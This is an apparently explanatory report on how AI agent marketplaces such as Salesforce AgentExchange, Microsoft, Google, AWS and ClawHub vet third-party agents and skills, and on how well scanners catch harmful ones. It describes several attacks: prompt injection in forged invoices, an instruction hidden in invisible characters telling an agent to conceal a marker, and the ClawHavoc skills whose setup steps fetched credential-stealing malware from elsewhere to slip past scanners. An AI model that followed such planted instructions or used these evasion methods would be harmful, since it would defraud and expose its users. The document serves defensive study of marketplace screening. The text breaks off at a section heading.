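# Who should audit and approve third-party AI agents sold through marketplaces

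## What is sold in an agent marketplace, and what has to be checked?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools, such as an email account or a company database, with limited human supervision. An agent marketplace is an online catalogue from which businesses, hospitals and public bodies get agents and agent add-ons made by others. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce each run one for business customers, and there are also open registries where almost anyone can publish. Someone has to decide whether an agent is safe to list and safe to install, check it again as it changes, and stop it if it does harm. These tasks could all fall to the marketplace operator (the company or project that runs the catalogue), the institution that buys the agent, or an independent third party, or they could be divided among them.

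Suppose a hospital group buys an agent for its accounts department. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches each one to a purchase order in the finance system, and can release the payment. It might pay a forged invoice or delay payment to a supplier of dialysis fluid. Such an agent is plausible, since *Enabling the agentic enterprise* (Thomas, 2026), Google Cloud's announcement of its agent catalogue, lists an agent from the tax software company Avalara that calculates taxes, files returns and manages invoicing.

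### Agents, skills and connectors

Accounts software could match invoices long before AI agents existed, by following rules a programmer had fixed, such as paying if the order number and the amount agree. An agent works out the steps for itself. *AI agent products*, a customer guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an agent as a general-purpose AI model, which does the reasoning and planning, combined with separate tools for searching records, calling other software or updating a system. If an invoice quotes the wrong order number, the hospital's agent may search for and find the right one, but it may also settle on another wrong number and pay the invoice.

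Marketplaces also carry parts for agents, such as skills. A skill is a folder containing a plain-language text file that explains how to do a particular kind of task, plus any scripts and reference documents the author chose to add. The agent loads the text file when the task seems to call for it. The hospital might install a skill that explains how to handle credit notes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the format to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which introduced it in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December; several dozen agent products now accept it. Writing a skill takes no programming, which is much of its appeal, but the agent follows the text as instructions, using whatever permissions it already has. If the invoice agent can release payments, a skill installed in it can direct it to do so.

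A connector gives an agent access to a tool or a data source. The hospital's agent would need one for the finance system and probably one for email. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard introduced in November 2024. Before it, linking ten AI applications to fifty tools could take up to 500 integrations, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of sixty implementations.

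OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins, which ran from 2023 to 2024, predated both formats and were much more restricted. A plugin ran on its maker's own servers, could perform only the operations on a declared list, and had to pass human review and automated checks before publication. Li and colleagues use plugins as a benchmark and find that the later formats have weaker safeguards. Neither MCP nor the skill format requires review, so whether anyone has reviewed a connector or skill depends on where the buyer got it.

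### Business catalogues and open registries

The operator of a business catalogue chooses whom to admit and reviews products in some way before listing or featuring them. For example, according to Salesforce's *What Is AgentExchange?*, a company must become a Salesforce partner before it can publish on AgentExchange. Customers' own administrators then find and install the products. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, relaunched the catalogue on 15 April 2026 by merging three older ones. According to Wall's *AgentExchange* (2026), it contains more than 10,000 Salesforce apps, 2,600 apps and agents for the messaging service Slack, and just over 1,000 agents, sub-agents (agents that work under another agent), tools and MCP connectors.

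AWS opened a section for agents and tools in its marketplace in July 2025. It had expected 50 partners and got 900, and the section had passed 3,400 listings by July 2026, according to *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026), an article from a series produced jointly with AWS. Microsoft (2025) reported over 3,000 AI apps and agents when it relaunched its marketplace in September 2025. By June 2026, the whole marketplace connected "tens of thousands" of cloud and AI products to millions of commercial customers (Microsoft, 2026), but that figure includes ordinary software. Google's April 2026 announcement names several dozen featured agents. None of these figures is an exact count of the agents on sale, and the operators count different things, so the figures indicate rough scale but can't be used to rank the marketplaces.

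Open registries are far larger. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Anyone whose account on the code-hosting site GitHub is old enough can upload to it, and the registry runs automated checks on uploads, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, reconstructed or crawled its contents for three dates and counted 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. The web-hosting company Vercel runs another registry, skills.sh, where users can install a skill with a single typed command. The all-time counter on Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, an undated page, shows 1,522,971 skills. That number probably includes many duplicates, since people copy skills freely from one place to another. A study of three distribution platforms and GitHub found 238,180 unique skills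 in March 2026.

Users do little to check most of the skills on ClawHub, a popular open registry. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments from users, and that the top tenth of skills accounted for 47% of all downloads.

A hospital cannot assume that it deals only with curated marketplaces. It may buy its invoice agent from a business catalogue while someone on its IT staff adds a skill from an open registry to a coding assistant on the same network. Skills.sh supports more than a dozen agents, including GitHub Copilot and others in ordinary office use.

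### Who takes part in one sale

Five parties have a stake in the hospital's purchase. An independent auditor, if there is one, is an additional party and sees whatever one of the five agrees to show.

| Party | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: the company that built the invoice agent | Its own code, instructions and test results; the agent's activity too, if it hosts the agent | The design, the updates, the choice of AI model |
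| Maker of the underlying model | How it trained and tested the model; requests to the model, if it hosts it | The model's behaviour, and when to replace or retire a version |
| Marketplace operator | What the seller submits; complaints and reviews from many buyers | Who may list, what appears in the catalogue, what comes out of it |
| Buyer: the hospital group | Its own data and systems, and what the agent does in them | Whether to install, which permissions to grant, which payments need a person's signature |
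| People affected: suppliers, staff, patients | The results, such as a payment that never came | Very little beyond the power to complain |

The boundaries in the table depend on how the seller delivers the agent. AWS offers two main routes. In one, the agent runs on the seller's servers, and the hospital uses an access key to send it invoices over the internet and get decisions back. The hospital can inspect every payment in its own finance system, but it can't inspect the agent that requested it. In the other, the hospital runs the agent as a container, a self-contained software package, inside its own AWS environment. There it can record what goes in and out and keep the version it tested, but the container may call an AI model that runs somewhere else.

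Some operators also run the platform on which the agents work, so they can see more of what the agents do than operators that only sell them. Thomas describes partner agents that run natively on Google's agent platform, where Google screens their traffic and gives each one a cryptographic identity so that a log can show which agent did what.

### Why checking an agent differs from checking an app

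Agents need checks beyond those app stores already apply to third-party software, partly because an agent's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same. OpenClaw states that each publication on ClawHub creates a fixed version record, so nobody can quietly swap the files that a scanner has inspected. But a skill's text may direct the agent to run a script, and the script may download more code from the internet, as Li and colleagues point out. Whoever controls the download address can change that code the day after the review. A seller that hosts its own agent can alter it directly on its own servers, as can a seller of ordinary web software. An agent's behaviour can also change because of its underlying model. If the model's maker replaces it with a newer one, the hospital's agent may start to judge doubtful invoices differently, although neither the seller nor the hospital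 has changed anything.

What an agent can do also depends on the permissions the buyer grants, which are not in the package a reviewer sees. An invoice agent that can only read the finance system and propose payments cannot pay anyone itself, but if the buyer lets the same software release payments, a mistake costs money. Xiong and Zhang point out that identical skill text can carry different capabilities in different installations. For example, Li and colleagues report that the same skill runs in an isolated environment when a developer uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, but can run with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

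*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skillsmp. It found evidence that half could run commands on the user's computer, 31% could send data out over the network, and 13% could reach passwords or other credentials. Seven in ten had at least one such elevated capability. The sample leaves out the most popular skills and the ones nobody uses, so these are not rates for the marketplaces as a whole. A capability also doesn't imply bad intent, since a skill for handling invoices may well need to read files.

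The user sees almost none of this when installing a skill. Authors may list the tools that a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so, and 59% of those understated what the package could do. Listing tools also switches off confirmation prompts the user would otherwise see, and it doesn't restrict what the skill can do. On an Android phone, by contrast, the operating system stops an app from using a permission it never requested. Reviewers can therefore infer some of an Android app's limits from its permissions, but they can't do the same with a skill's tool list.

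Checks also have to cover the other agents an agent works with. Several products in Google's catalogue are teams of agents. Pluto7's supply-chain agent directs more than 50 sub-agents, and other products use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents from different makers. Suppose the hospital already has a purchasing agent that creates purchase orders. The invoice agent pays when an invoice matches an order, which is a sensible control as long as the orders are genuine. If a fraudster tricks the purchasing agent into creating a false order and then sends a matching invoice, the invoice agent will pay it, just as its seller promised. Each agent could pass a separate test, and the hospital would still lose the money. Li and colleagues include this spread from one agent to the next among their seven categories of threat to skills.

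### Four tasks

Vetting an agent involves at least four jobs, though people often speak of it as one decision. A party that is well placed to do one of these jobs may be badly placed to do another.

Approval for listing is the decision to let an agent into the catalogue. It happens once for all buyers, before anyone knows what permissions a particular hospital will grant. Who can judge for every buyer, without knowing those permissions, whether the invoice agent does what its seller claims and hides nothing harmful?

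Approval for installation is the decision to let an agent into one institution. Google already separates this decision from its own review. It evaluates the agents it features, and then the customer's administrators approve or refuse each employee's request. Permission to buy a tool is also separate from approval to install it, because the IT department may still reject the way the seller handles data. Since November 2026, AWS has let customers' own AI agents buy software in its marketplace within a set budget. According to the marketplace's head, Matt Yanchyshyn, the buyer is responsible for setting the limits (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*).

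There is pressure to hurry this step. In a June 2026 survey by the software review site G2, 39% of business software buyers named IT security reviews as the biggest delay after they had chosen a product. A single review can mean checking a seller against 50 or 60 requirements. *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS has made some products available to American customers with only an email address and a credit card. This helps a finance manager who has no AWS account, but it removes a step at which the IT department might have learned of the purchase. The hospital still needs someone who knows enough to decide whether this agent may enter its finance system and how much it may pay without a signature.

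An audit is a structured examination of an agent or its seller against stated criteria, ending in a reported opinion. It can inform either kind of approval, but it is not itself an approval. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. The hospital might learn from such a report that the seller guards its customers' data well, but it would not learn how often the agent pays the wrong invoice. Who has enough access to find faults of that kind, and enough independence for a hospital to rely on the findings?

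Monitoring means continuing to observe what an installed agent does, with the means to stop it. Revocation means withdrawing an agent's approval or disabling copies already in use. Taking an agent out of a catalogue stops new sales, but does not by itself stop the copy in the hospital's accounts department. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had already registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for overseeing agents from Microsoft and other makers, by November 2026, after its launch that May. Wall, who discloses advisory ties to Salesforce, asks who decides when an agent's behaviour drifts after deployment, and notes that Salesforce's launch material left the question open. If the invoice agent began to release payments that it would have held back a month earlier, someone would have to notice, and someone would need both the authority and the means to switch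 it off.

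## What do marketplace operators check before they list an agent?

Business marketplaces check an agent much like any other cloud software. Their reviewers look for security holes in its code and servers, permissions it doesn't need and missing paperwork. A few operators also run the agent to see what it does. Open registries leave most of the checking to automated scanners. An approval of the hospital's invoice agent could therefore mean different things, depending on which catalogue gave it and how much the seller has changed the agent since.

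### Salesforce's security test and its extra rules for agents

A seller must pass a security review before distributing a packaged product through AgentExchange. Salesforce's *How the AgentExchange Security Review Works* describes five stages: the seller submits the product, one team checks that the submission is complete, the product joins a queue, another team tests it, and the seller gets the result.

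The seller does much of the work before submission. It has to run the automated scans Salesforce requires for that type of product, test by hand, and fix each problem or explain why it is a false alarm. Salesforce's *Required Materials for Security Review Submission* also requires a working test installation, user documentation and logins for any outside service the product uses. The testers typically follow the customer's data wherever it goes. If the invoice agent sent scanned invoices to its seller's server, they would also test whether that transfer was secure.

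Salesforce estimates that verifying a submission takes one to two weeks and the first test takes three to four. A retest after repairs takes another two to three. A seller that fails once and then passes can expect to wait six to nine weeks, not counting time spent on repairs.

The guide describes the review as "a black-box, time-limited process". In black-box testing, testers probe a running product from outside instead of studying how it works inside, although here they also receive the seller's scan reports. They report examples of each type of flaw and leave the seller to find the rest, and they sometimes miss a whole type the first time.

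The seller pays for the review unless the product is free to customers. An older edition of the guide, Salesforce's *AppExchange Security Review Fees*, listed a fee of $999 per review to "help cover the cost", which suggests that Salesforce paid part of it. According to Salesforce's *AgentExchange Security Review Stages*, a seller who has to change code after a failure pays again for the retest, but one who only has to show that a finding was a false alarm does not.

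The core of this procedure predates the agents. AgentExchange opened in March 2025, Techzine reports, but Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* (2023) took effect in August 2023. Salesforce has since added rules for products built on Agentforce, its platform for agents.

Several of the added rules concern custom actions, the operations a seller writes for an agent to perform, such as looking up an order or changing a record. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires the agent to ask the user for confirmation before it changes the customer's data or does something sensitive, such as sending an email on the user's behalf. It also bars custom actions from using outside model services such as OpenAI's, so sellers must use the models Agentforce offers.

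Another rule covers agents that deal with the public, such as Salesforce's example of a shopping agent that answers questions about orders. The shopper proves who they are with a one-time password, and the system stores the verified identity in a field that the shopper cannot edit. When the shopper asks about an order, the action takes the identity from that field and returns only orders that belong to it. A fraudster who types in someone else's order number gets nothing, even if the message persuades the model, because ordinary code enforces the restriction. The seller's code must also treat anything the model writes as untrusted. For example, it must check the format of any record number the model supplies before using it.

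The rules are vaguer about prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text that the agent reads. For example, a forged invoice might include a line telling the agent that the finance director has already approved it. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Prompts* requires sellers to guard against such attacks but lets them choose how, and warns that guidance in this area is still evolving.

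For the hospital, the confirmation rule would probably matter most. If releasing a payment were a custom action, someone in accounts would have to approve it before any money left. A reviewer can quickly and reliably verify compliance by looking at a single setting in the package, but that check doesn't show how often the agent proposes the wrong payment, or whether a clerk who confirms 200 payments a day still reads them.

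### Microsoft's questionnaire and audit

Microsoft has three successive checks for agents, add-ins and apps that work with Microsoft 365, its office software. The first, publisher verification, confirms that the company behind the product is authentic. For the second, publisher attestation, the seller fills in a questionnaire covering more than 80 factors in security, data handling and legal compliance. Microsoft says most sellers can finish it in an hour or less, and it publishes the answers for customers to read. Analysts check the form for consistency and would query a broken link, but Microsoft doesn't independently verify the answers. If the invoice agent's seller wrote that the agent deletes every invoice after 30 days, the hospital would have only the seller's word for it.

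Certification goes much further. Microsoft calls it an independent security and privacy audit. The audit is independent of the seller, but Microsoft runs both the certification programme and the marketplace. The seller has 14 days to supply diagrams and inventories of its systems, which an analyst uses to decide what to examine. The seller then has 60 days to prove that each required control is in place, and the analyst can grant up to 60 more. Proof can include policy documents, system settings, screenshots, contracts or meeting minutes. Analysts can also interview staff or watch a shared screen.

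Microsoft's analysts sample one system component if the seller has five or fewer, two if it has six to ten, three if it has 11 to 30, and four if it has more than 30. Four is a small sample for a large seller. If a company had failed to patch 20 of its 200 servers, a random sample of four would miss all 20 about 65% of the time. The analysts instead choose components of different types and in different places, which helps if the unpatched servers are unusual in some way. They can also enlarge the sample when they notice discrepancies, but they wouldn't notice the problem if the first four servers were all patched.

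Each control has a score from 1 to 3 based on its risk, and a seller must reach a minimum percentage in each of three security areas. Microsoft does not disclose these minimums, so a hospital can't know from the badge alone how much a seller can miss and still pass. A seller fails for some faults regardless of its total score, such as requesting more permissions than the product needs or letting administrators log in without a second proof of identity.

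An agent that connects to services outside Microsoft also needs a yearly penetration test, in which an outside firm attacks the seller's systems to find ways in. If the seller doesn't already commission one every year, Microsoft will pay for it, within limits. The hospital may be able to see some of the results, because administrators at customer organisations can view the evidence a seller uploads unless the seller unticks the box that allows this.

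### Google and AWS check that an agent really is one

According to Thomas, Google gives an agent the label "Google Cloud Ready - Gemini Enterprise" only after it passes a four-step evaluation of basic functionality, output accuracy, autonomous execution and enterprise standards. Google also requires partner agents to use Google Cloud and a model from its own catalogue. Of the checks described so far, the accuracy step comes closest to testing whether the agent matches invoices to the right orders, which is what the hospital most wants to know. But Thomas gives no pass mark or number of test cases, and the evaluation applies to the agents that Google features, which may not be all the agents in its marketplace.

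The autonomy step seems to be mainly about honest labelling. Thomas complains that the market is full of passive chatbots and rigid workflows sold as agents. AWS has had a similar concern, and its *Document history* records that in October 2025 it added a note about confirming that agents use reasoning models and demonstrate autonomous capabilities. Such checks protect buyers from paying for an agent and getting a chatbot, but they don't show that the autonomy is safe. They are also in tension with Salesforce's confirmation rule, since an agent that asks before every change is less autonomous.

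AWS reviews products that sellers host themselves against written guidelines at submission and continues to review them afterwards. On 30 April 2026 it added a section of security policies to the guidelines, including policies on data protection, vulnerability management and incident response. If a hosted product also places a container in the buyer's AWS account, the seller has to scan the container with an AWS tool and prove that the scan found no critical vulnerabilities. Such a scan might catch an outdated encryption library in the invoice agent, but it would not catch an instruction to pay any invoice marked "urgent".

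AWS has a separate list of requirements for containers that run on Bedrock AgentCore, its hosting service for agents. AWS says these requirements are meant to ensure that the container works properly there.

### Open registries and their borrowed scanners

Open registries handle far more items than any team could test by hand, and their checks are mostly automated. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the checks that four of these registries reported in June 2026.

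ClawHub used two scanners made by other organisations. VirusTotal is an online service that looks for known malware. SkillSpector, an open-source tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, looks for dangers particular to skills, such as hidden instructions and excessive permissions. ClawHub also had a language model judge each skill on five points:

- whether the skill's abilities fit its stated purpose
- whether its instructions stay within that purpose
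- whether installing it is risky
- whether it asks for more passwords and keys than it needs
- whether it seeks lasting access or unreasonable privileges

VirusTotal and SkillSpector often disagreed. Among the software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues collected from ClawHub, both scanners marked 19.6% as suspicious, VirusTotal alone marked another 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone another 17.3%. When the researchers read the disputed cases, they found that VirusTotal had mainly flagged risky code, such as scripts that a skill fetches from elsewhere and runs. SkillSpector had more often flagged overly broad instructions or permissions with no clear limit. A flag doesn't prove that a skill is harmful, but these differences are a good reason to run both scanners.

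All these skills were in the registry despite the flags. The language model had also marked the scope of instructions as a "concern" in 24% of them, and passwords and keys in 20%. So a skill that gets a bad result on ClawHub can stay listed with a warning label, and anyone may still install it. Salesforce, by contrast, doesn't let a seller list a product that has failed its review.

The other three registries differed widely in what they evaluated. SkillHub scored skills on six qualities, including security, innovation and clarity. SkillNet rated skills on safety, completeness, cost, ease of maintenance and whether they ran reliably in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. It rated 82% of the skills good for safety and none poor, so the rating does little to distinguish between them. SkillsMP supplied 46% of the skills in the study, more than any other registry, but provided no evaluations.

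The security company Tenable has tried to review an open registry more fully. Its CyberAgents Exchange, which lists agents, skills and connectors for security work, opened in August 2026 and had just over 100 listings by 3 September. That day, Tenable (2026) announced an inspection service built with OpenAI and due that month. Every submission gets a basic review, and the new service is for selected high-risk ones.

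Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes an inspection that starts with a standard AI model, which checks that the listing matches the code and gathers evidence about the author, including signs of a throwaway account. A Tenable scanner then looks for exposed personal data and prompt injection. In one sample skill, part of a line looked blank on screen but held an instruction in invisible characters that a model would still read. The instruction told the agent to add a marker to its output and not to mention it.

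An OpenAI model examines the submission next. Plain instructions go to a standard model, and code that handles passwords or scans networks goes to one specialised in security, because a standard model may hedge or refuse to describe such code. Tenable doesn't count a refusal as a pass. Human reviewers also take part. After the source review, Tenable installs the submission on a clean, isolated system, following only the documented steps, and compares what it does with what the documentation claims. If an invoice agent was documented as only reading the ledger but tried to write to it during the test, the mismatch would become a finding. However, the clean system would hold none of the hospital's invoices, and software that misbehaves only under certain conditions might never encounter those conditions there.

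### What happens when the seller releases a new version

Salesforce lets a new version inherit the approval of the one before it. In an example from Salesforce's *Listing Readiness for Managed Packages*, version 1.0.0 passes the review and the seller builds versions 1.1.0, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0 from it. The seller can list all three at once, although Salesforce has tested none of them. The seller can also list a new version while Salesforce is re-examining an approved older one. Buyers can see this in the listing, which gives both the current version and the last one Salesforce reviewed, with the date.

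One argument for the policy is that a test takes three to four weeks, and customers would have to wait that long for security repairs if every version had to be tested first. Salesforce tries to compensate for the untested versions by re-reviewing products later, and its *Periodic Security Re-Reviews on AgentExchange* describes these re-reviews as similar in scope to the first review. Salesforce selects products by time since listing and estimated risk. A product that has changed significantly will probably be selected, but a low-risk product may not be. Sellers can also volunteer for a re-review, but they have to pay the fee, so few have much reason to unless they want a more recent date on the listing.

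Microsoft renews both attestation and certification every year. Between renewals, it relies on the seller to report significant changes to a certified product. Tenable is much stricter, tying each review to one saved snapshot of the code and requiring a new review after any material change. With about 100 listings, it can promise this more easily than AgentExchange, which has thousands. Tenable says its exchange stores only a description of each item, while the code stays in the contributor's own repository. A user who downloads the latest code may therefore get a newer version than the one Tenable inspected.

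A change of AI model is harder to detect because it produces no new version to review. Salesforce is better placed than most operators to notice one, since custom actions have to use models that Agentforce provides and Salesforce should know when a model changes. Its re-review guidance does not list a model change as a trigger, though a risk assessment could take it into account.

If a product fails a re-review, Salesforce typically gives the seller 60 days to fix it, and removes the listing from public view only in extreme cases or if the seller misses the deadline. A Salesforce review can also expire for reasons unrelated to safety, such as unpaid revenue sharing. A seller that misses Microsoft's yearly recertification loses its badge and the right to advertise the product as certified. AWS says it regularly scans listed products, tells sellers about any problem that could affect customers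 and allows a grace period. It may close a product to new subscribers until the seller has fixed the problem.

### Checks from app stores and checks on behaviour

The table sets the main procedures side by side. A dash marks a point on which the sources named above give no details.

| Review | Who checks | What they examine | Who pays | What prompts a new review | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
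| Salesforce security review | Seller runs scans; Salesforce tests | Code, connected services, design rules for agents | Seller, unless the product is free | Risk, time since listing or seller's request | Delisting, usually after 60 days to repair |
| Microsoft 365 certification | Analysts; outside firm for penetration test | Seller's systems, permissions and documents | Microsoft covers some penetration tests | Yearly renewal; seller reports big changes | Loss of badge |
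| Google's "Ready" label | Google | Function, accuracy, autonomy, enterprise standards | – | – | – |
| AWS review of hosted products | AWS; seller scans containers | Compliance with guidelines; known flaws in containers | – | Continuing review | Product closed to new subscribers |
| ClawHub | VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a language model | Files, instructions, requested access | – | – | – |
| CyberAgents Exchange inspector | Tenable and OpenAI's models | Author, instructions, code, behaviour in a test run | – | Any material change | – |

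Much of the third column would apply equally to software without AI. Microsoft's penetration testers, for example, fail a product that is vulnerable to SQL injection or cross-site scripting, two long-known ways of inserting malicious commands into a database or a web page. These checks are still worth having, because a thief who breaks into the seller's server can steal the hospital's bank details even if the agent matches invoices well. Microsoft's certification also has a part called Responsible AI, but the automatic failures it lists concern things like permissions, patching and administrator logins, not an agent's decisions.

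Other checks, such as Salesforce's confirmation rule and SkillSpector's search for hidden instructions, are specific to agents but examine how the seller built them. Fewer checks involve running the agent. Google tests accuracy and autonomy, SkillNet tests whether a skill can run, and Tenable compares a skill's actions with its documentation.

The forged invoice's hidden instruction reaches the agent months after listing, in a document that no reviewer has seen, so neither a container scan nor a search of the agent's own files can find it. Salesforce requires a defence against such instructions but doesn't name a test that the defence must pass. To find out whether it works, someone has to give the agent hostile invoices and count how many it pays. Thomas doesn't specify whether Google's accuracy step includes invoices like that or only honest ones.

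## How well does marketplace screening find harmful agents?

Automated scanners on open registries catch many harmful skills but miss others, and most of their warnings are probably about skills that aren't malicious. The main studies of the scanners' accuracy cover open registries, so their findings apply most directly to the member of the hospital's IT staff who adds a skill to a coding assistant, and only indirectly to the purchase of an invoice agent from a business catalogue.

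### ClawHavoc

On 31 January 2026, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills to ClawHub, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi exposed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc. By 5 February, another security firm had traced at least 1,184 malicious packages in the registry's history to twelve accounts, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. One account had published 677 of them. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

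Many of the skills were disguised as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers, and came with hundreds of lines of convincing documentation. The setup section listed a helper program to install first, which was malware that collected saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was usually on another website, so a scanner checking the package for malicious code would have found little more than installation instructions.

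Other investigators counted far fewer malicious skills. Koi's first audit found 341 among 2,857 (The Hacker News, 2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) reports 76 confirmed among 3,984. The team, from the security company Snyk, counted each skill once, even if it had several versions, and did not have time to check by hand everything its scanner had flagged. Antiy counted packages, including those that ClawHub had already removed.

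Two of the twelve accounts published 90% of the packages that Antiy found. A cap on uploads from new accounts would have slowed them down without anyone reading the skills, although the attackers could have opened more accounts. ClawHub instead removed skills by hand and added a report button, hiding any skill that three different users had reported. On 5 February, 60 packages from one of the accounts were still available. They showed 14,285 downloads, though Li and colleagues note that the attackers inflated the counts.

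ClawHub then added automatic checks by VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that these checks had not blocked. Two used the same setup trick as ClawHavoc, months after Koi had described it. Another gave financial advice and steered users to links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time. A purchasing skill could harm a hospital in a similar way by quietly favouring one supplier. The five cases don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many harmful skills there were in total.

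### How ClawHub's scanners compare with human reviewers

Xiong and Zhang tried to measure how often screening misses harmful skills on ClawHub, a registry that had nearly doubled in 91 days and held far more skills than people could read. They compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed: VirusTotal, a scanner based on a language model, and a static analyser, which inspects a skill's files without running them. Of the 61,990 skills on which all three gave a usable verdict, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner but only 446 by all three, so the scanners disagreed about the other 23,702. Nearly all the flags were mild. The language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

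To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 deserved a flag. By their labels, the language-model scanner caught 61.06% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal caught 25.11% and the static analyser caught 21.67%. The three scanners also wrongly flagged about 19%, 15% and 5% of the acceptable skills, respectively.

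The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276, less than half a percent of those that all three scanners had judged. To ensure that people and scanners had seen the same files, the researchers kept only skills whose current version exactly matched a copy archived in March. This excluded every skill published or changed since then, and anything ClawHub had removed before June. The removed skills probably included the most blatant malware, so the scanners may do better on fresh uploads than these figures suggest. Xiong and Zhang give a margin of error of 53% to 70% for the language-model scanner's sensitivity, but it covers only the sampling error from drawing 180 skills from the pool, so the figures are estimates for those 276 skills and not for ClawHub as a whole.

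The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills in the pool should have been flagged, and that about 37 of those got past all three scanners. Together, the scanners therefore caught about 65%, barely more than the language-model scanner caught alone.

### Six scanners tested on known malicious skills

In Xiong and Zhang's study, a flag meant that a skill raised a definite concern, such as one about privacy or money, that a person should review. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had a narrower focus, measuring how well scanners separate skills designed to harm their users from harmless ones. It excluded skills that were merely risky or whose purpose was unclear, leaving 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. These add up to 1,477, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 1,147.

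The study tested six scanners, four of which are used by registries. Four of the six can use a language model, and for these the table gives the result with whichever of three models produced the best overall score.

| Scanner | Registries using it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
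| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| ClawHub's own rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skillscan-security | None | 14.9% | 50.4% |

Cisco's scanner had the best overall score among those that registries use. ClawHub's own rules never flagged a harmless skill, but they caught only about one malicious skill in fourteen. Skill-vetter had the best balance, but none of the registries in the study used it.

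Yang and colleagues then read the reports behind the errors. Of the findings that led to false alarms, 36% concerned access to passwords, keys or local files, often for good reasons. For example, a scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent an access key back to the service that had issued it, which is an ordinary way to log in. An honest invoice skill could easily set off the same alarm because it has to log in to the finance system.

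Some false alarms came from wording. One skill included an instruction not to ask the user's permission before moving to the next phase of a task, and a scanner flagged it as an attempt to get around security. The instruction was harmless there, but in an agent that releases payments it might be the most important line in the file, so a reviewer has to know what the skill is for.

Scanners that apply only fixed rules mostly missed harmful skills because they failed to detect the harmful part, especially when it was written in plain language rather than code. Scanners that use a language model had detected the harmful content in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner, but then rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it on review. They often dismissed it because the package contained no harmful code of its own, even when its instructions sent the user elsewhere to get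 some, as in ClawHavoc. AI-Infra-Guard detected that one skill was written to bias company valuations, but dismissed this as a compliance issue rather than a security threat. A hospital choosing an agent for its accounts department would want to know about both kinds of problem.

Some of these errors look fixable. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions using what they had learned, its false alarms with one model fell from about 66 to 9 in a fresh set of 150 harmless skills, and its misses fell from about 11 to 6 in 150 malicious ones.

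Scanners that use a language model can also give different verdicts when they scan the same skill again. Yang and colleagues ran four of these scanners three times each, with identical settings, on 129 real skills from public registries. AI-Infra-Guard's verdict varied between runs for 64% of the skills and skill-scanner's for 16%, so whether a skill passes can depend partly on chance in difficult cases.

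### Why the two studies disagree

The best scanner in Xiong and Zhang's study missed 39% of the skills it should have flagged, while Cisco's scanner missed under 5% in the later study. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the studies counted as harmful. By Xiong and Zhang's standard, about four in ten skills in the pool should have been flagged. Skills that researchers have confirmed as malicious are far rarer. A skill built to steal passwords is also easier to recognise than one that handles them carelessly.

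Researchers wrote 643 of the 886 malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' sample, following set patterns of attack, and the scanners generally did worse on skills that real attackers had published. Performance also varied greatly between collections. Using the same model, skill-vetter missed 7% of malicious skills in the main test but about 109 of 154, or 71%, in a collection that the researchers had kept aside.

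ClawHub's static analysis caught 22% of harmful skills in one study and 7% in the other, which may be partly because the studies set different thresholds for a flag. Xiong and Zhang counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious, while Yang and colleagues counted a skill as caught by ClawHub's own rules only if the verdict was malicious.

Other results vary widely. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub and reports that some missed up to 89%. Snyk's detectors for critical problems caught 90% to 100% of the malicious skills its team had confirmed. But the team had found those skills by checking what the detectors flagged, so the test could not include any skill that all the detectors missed.

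None of these figures measures a scanner's sensitivity in general, so a registry that wants to know how well its screening works would have to test its own scanners, at the settings it uses, on a sample of recent uploads.

### What a warning is worth

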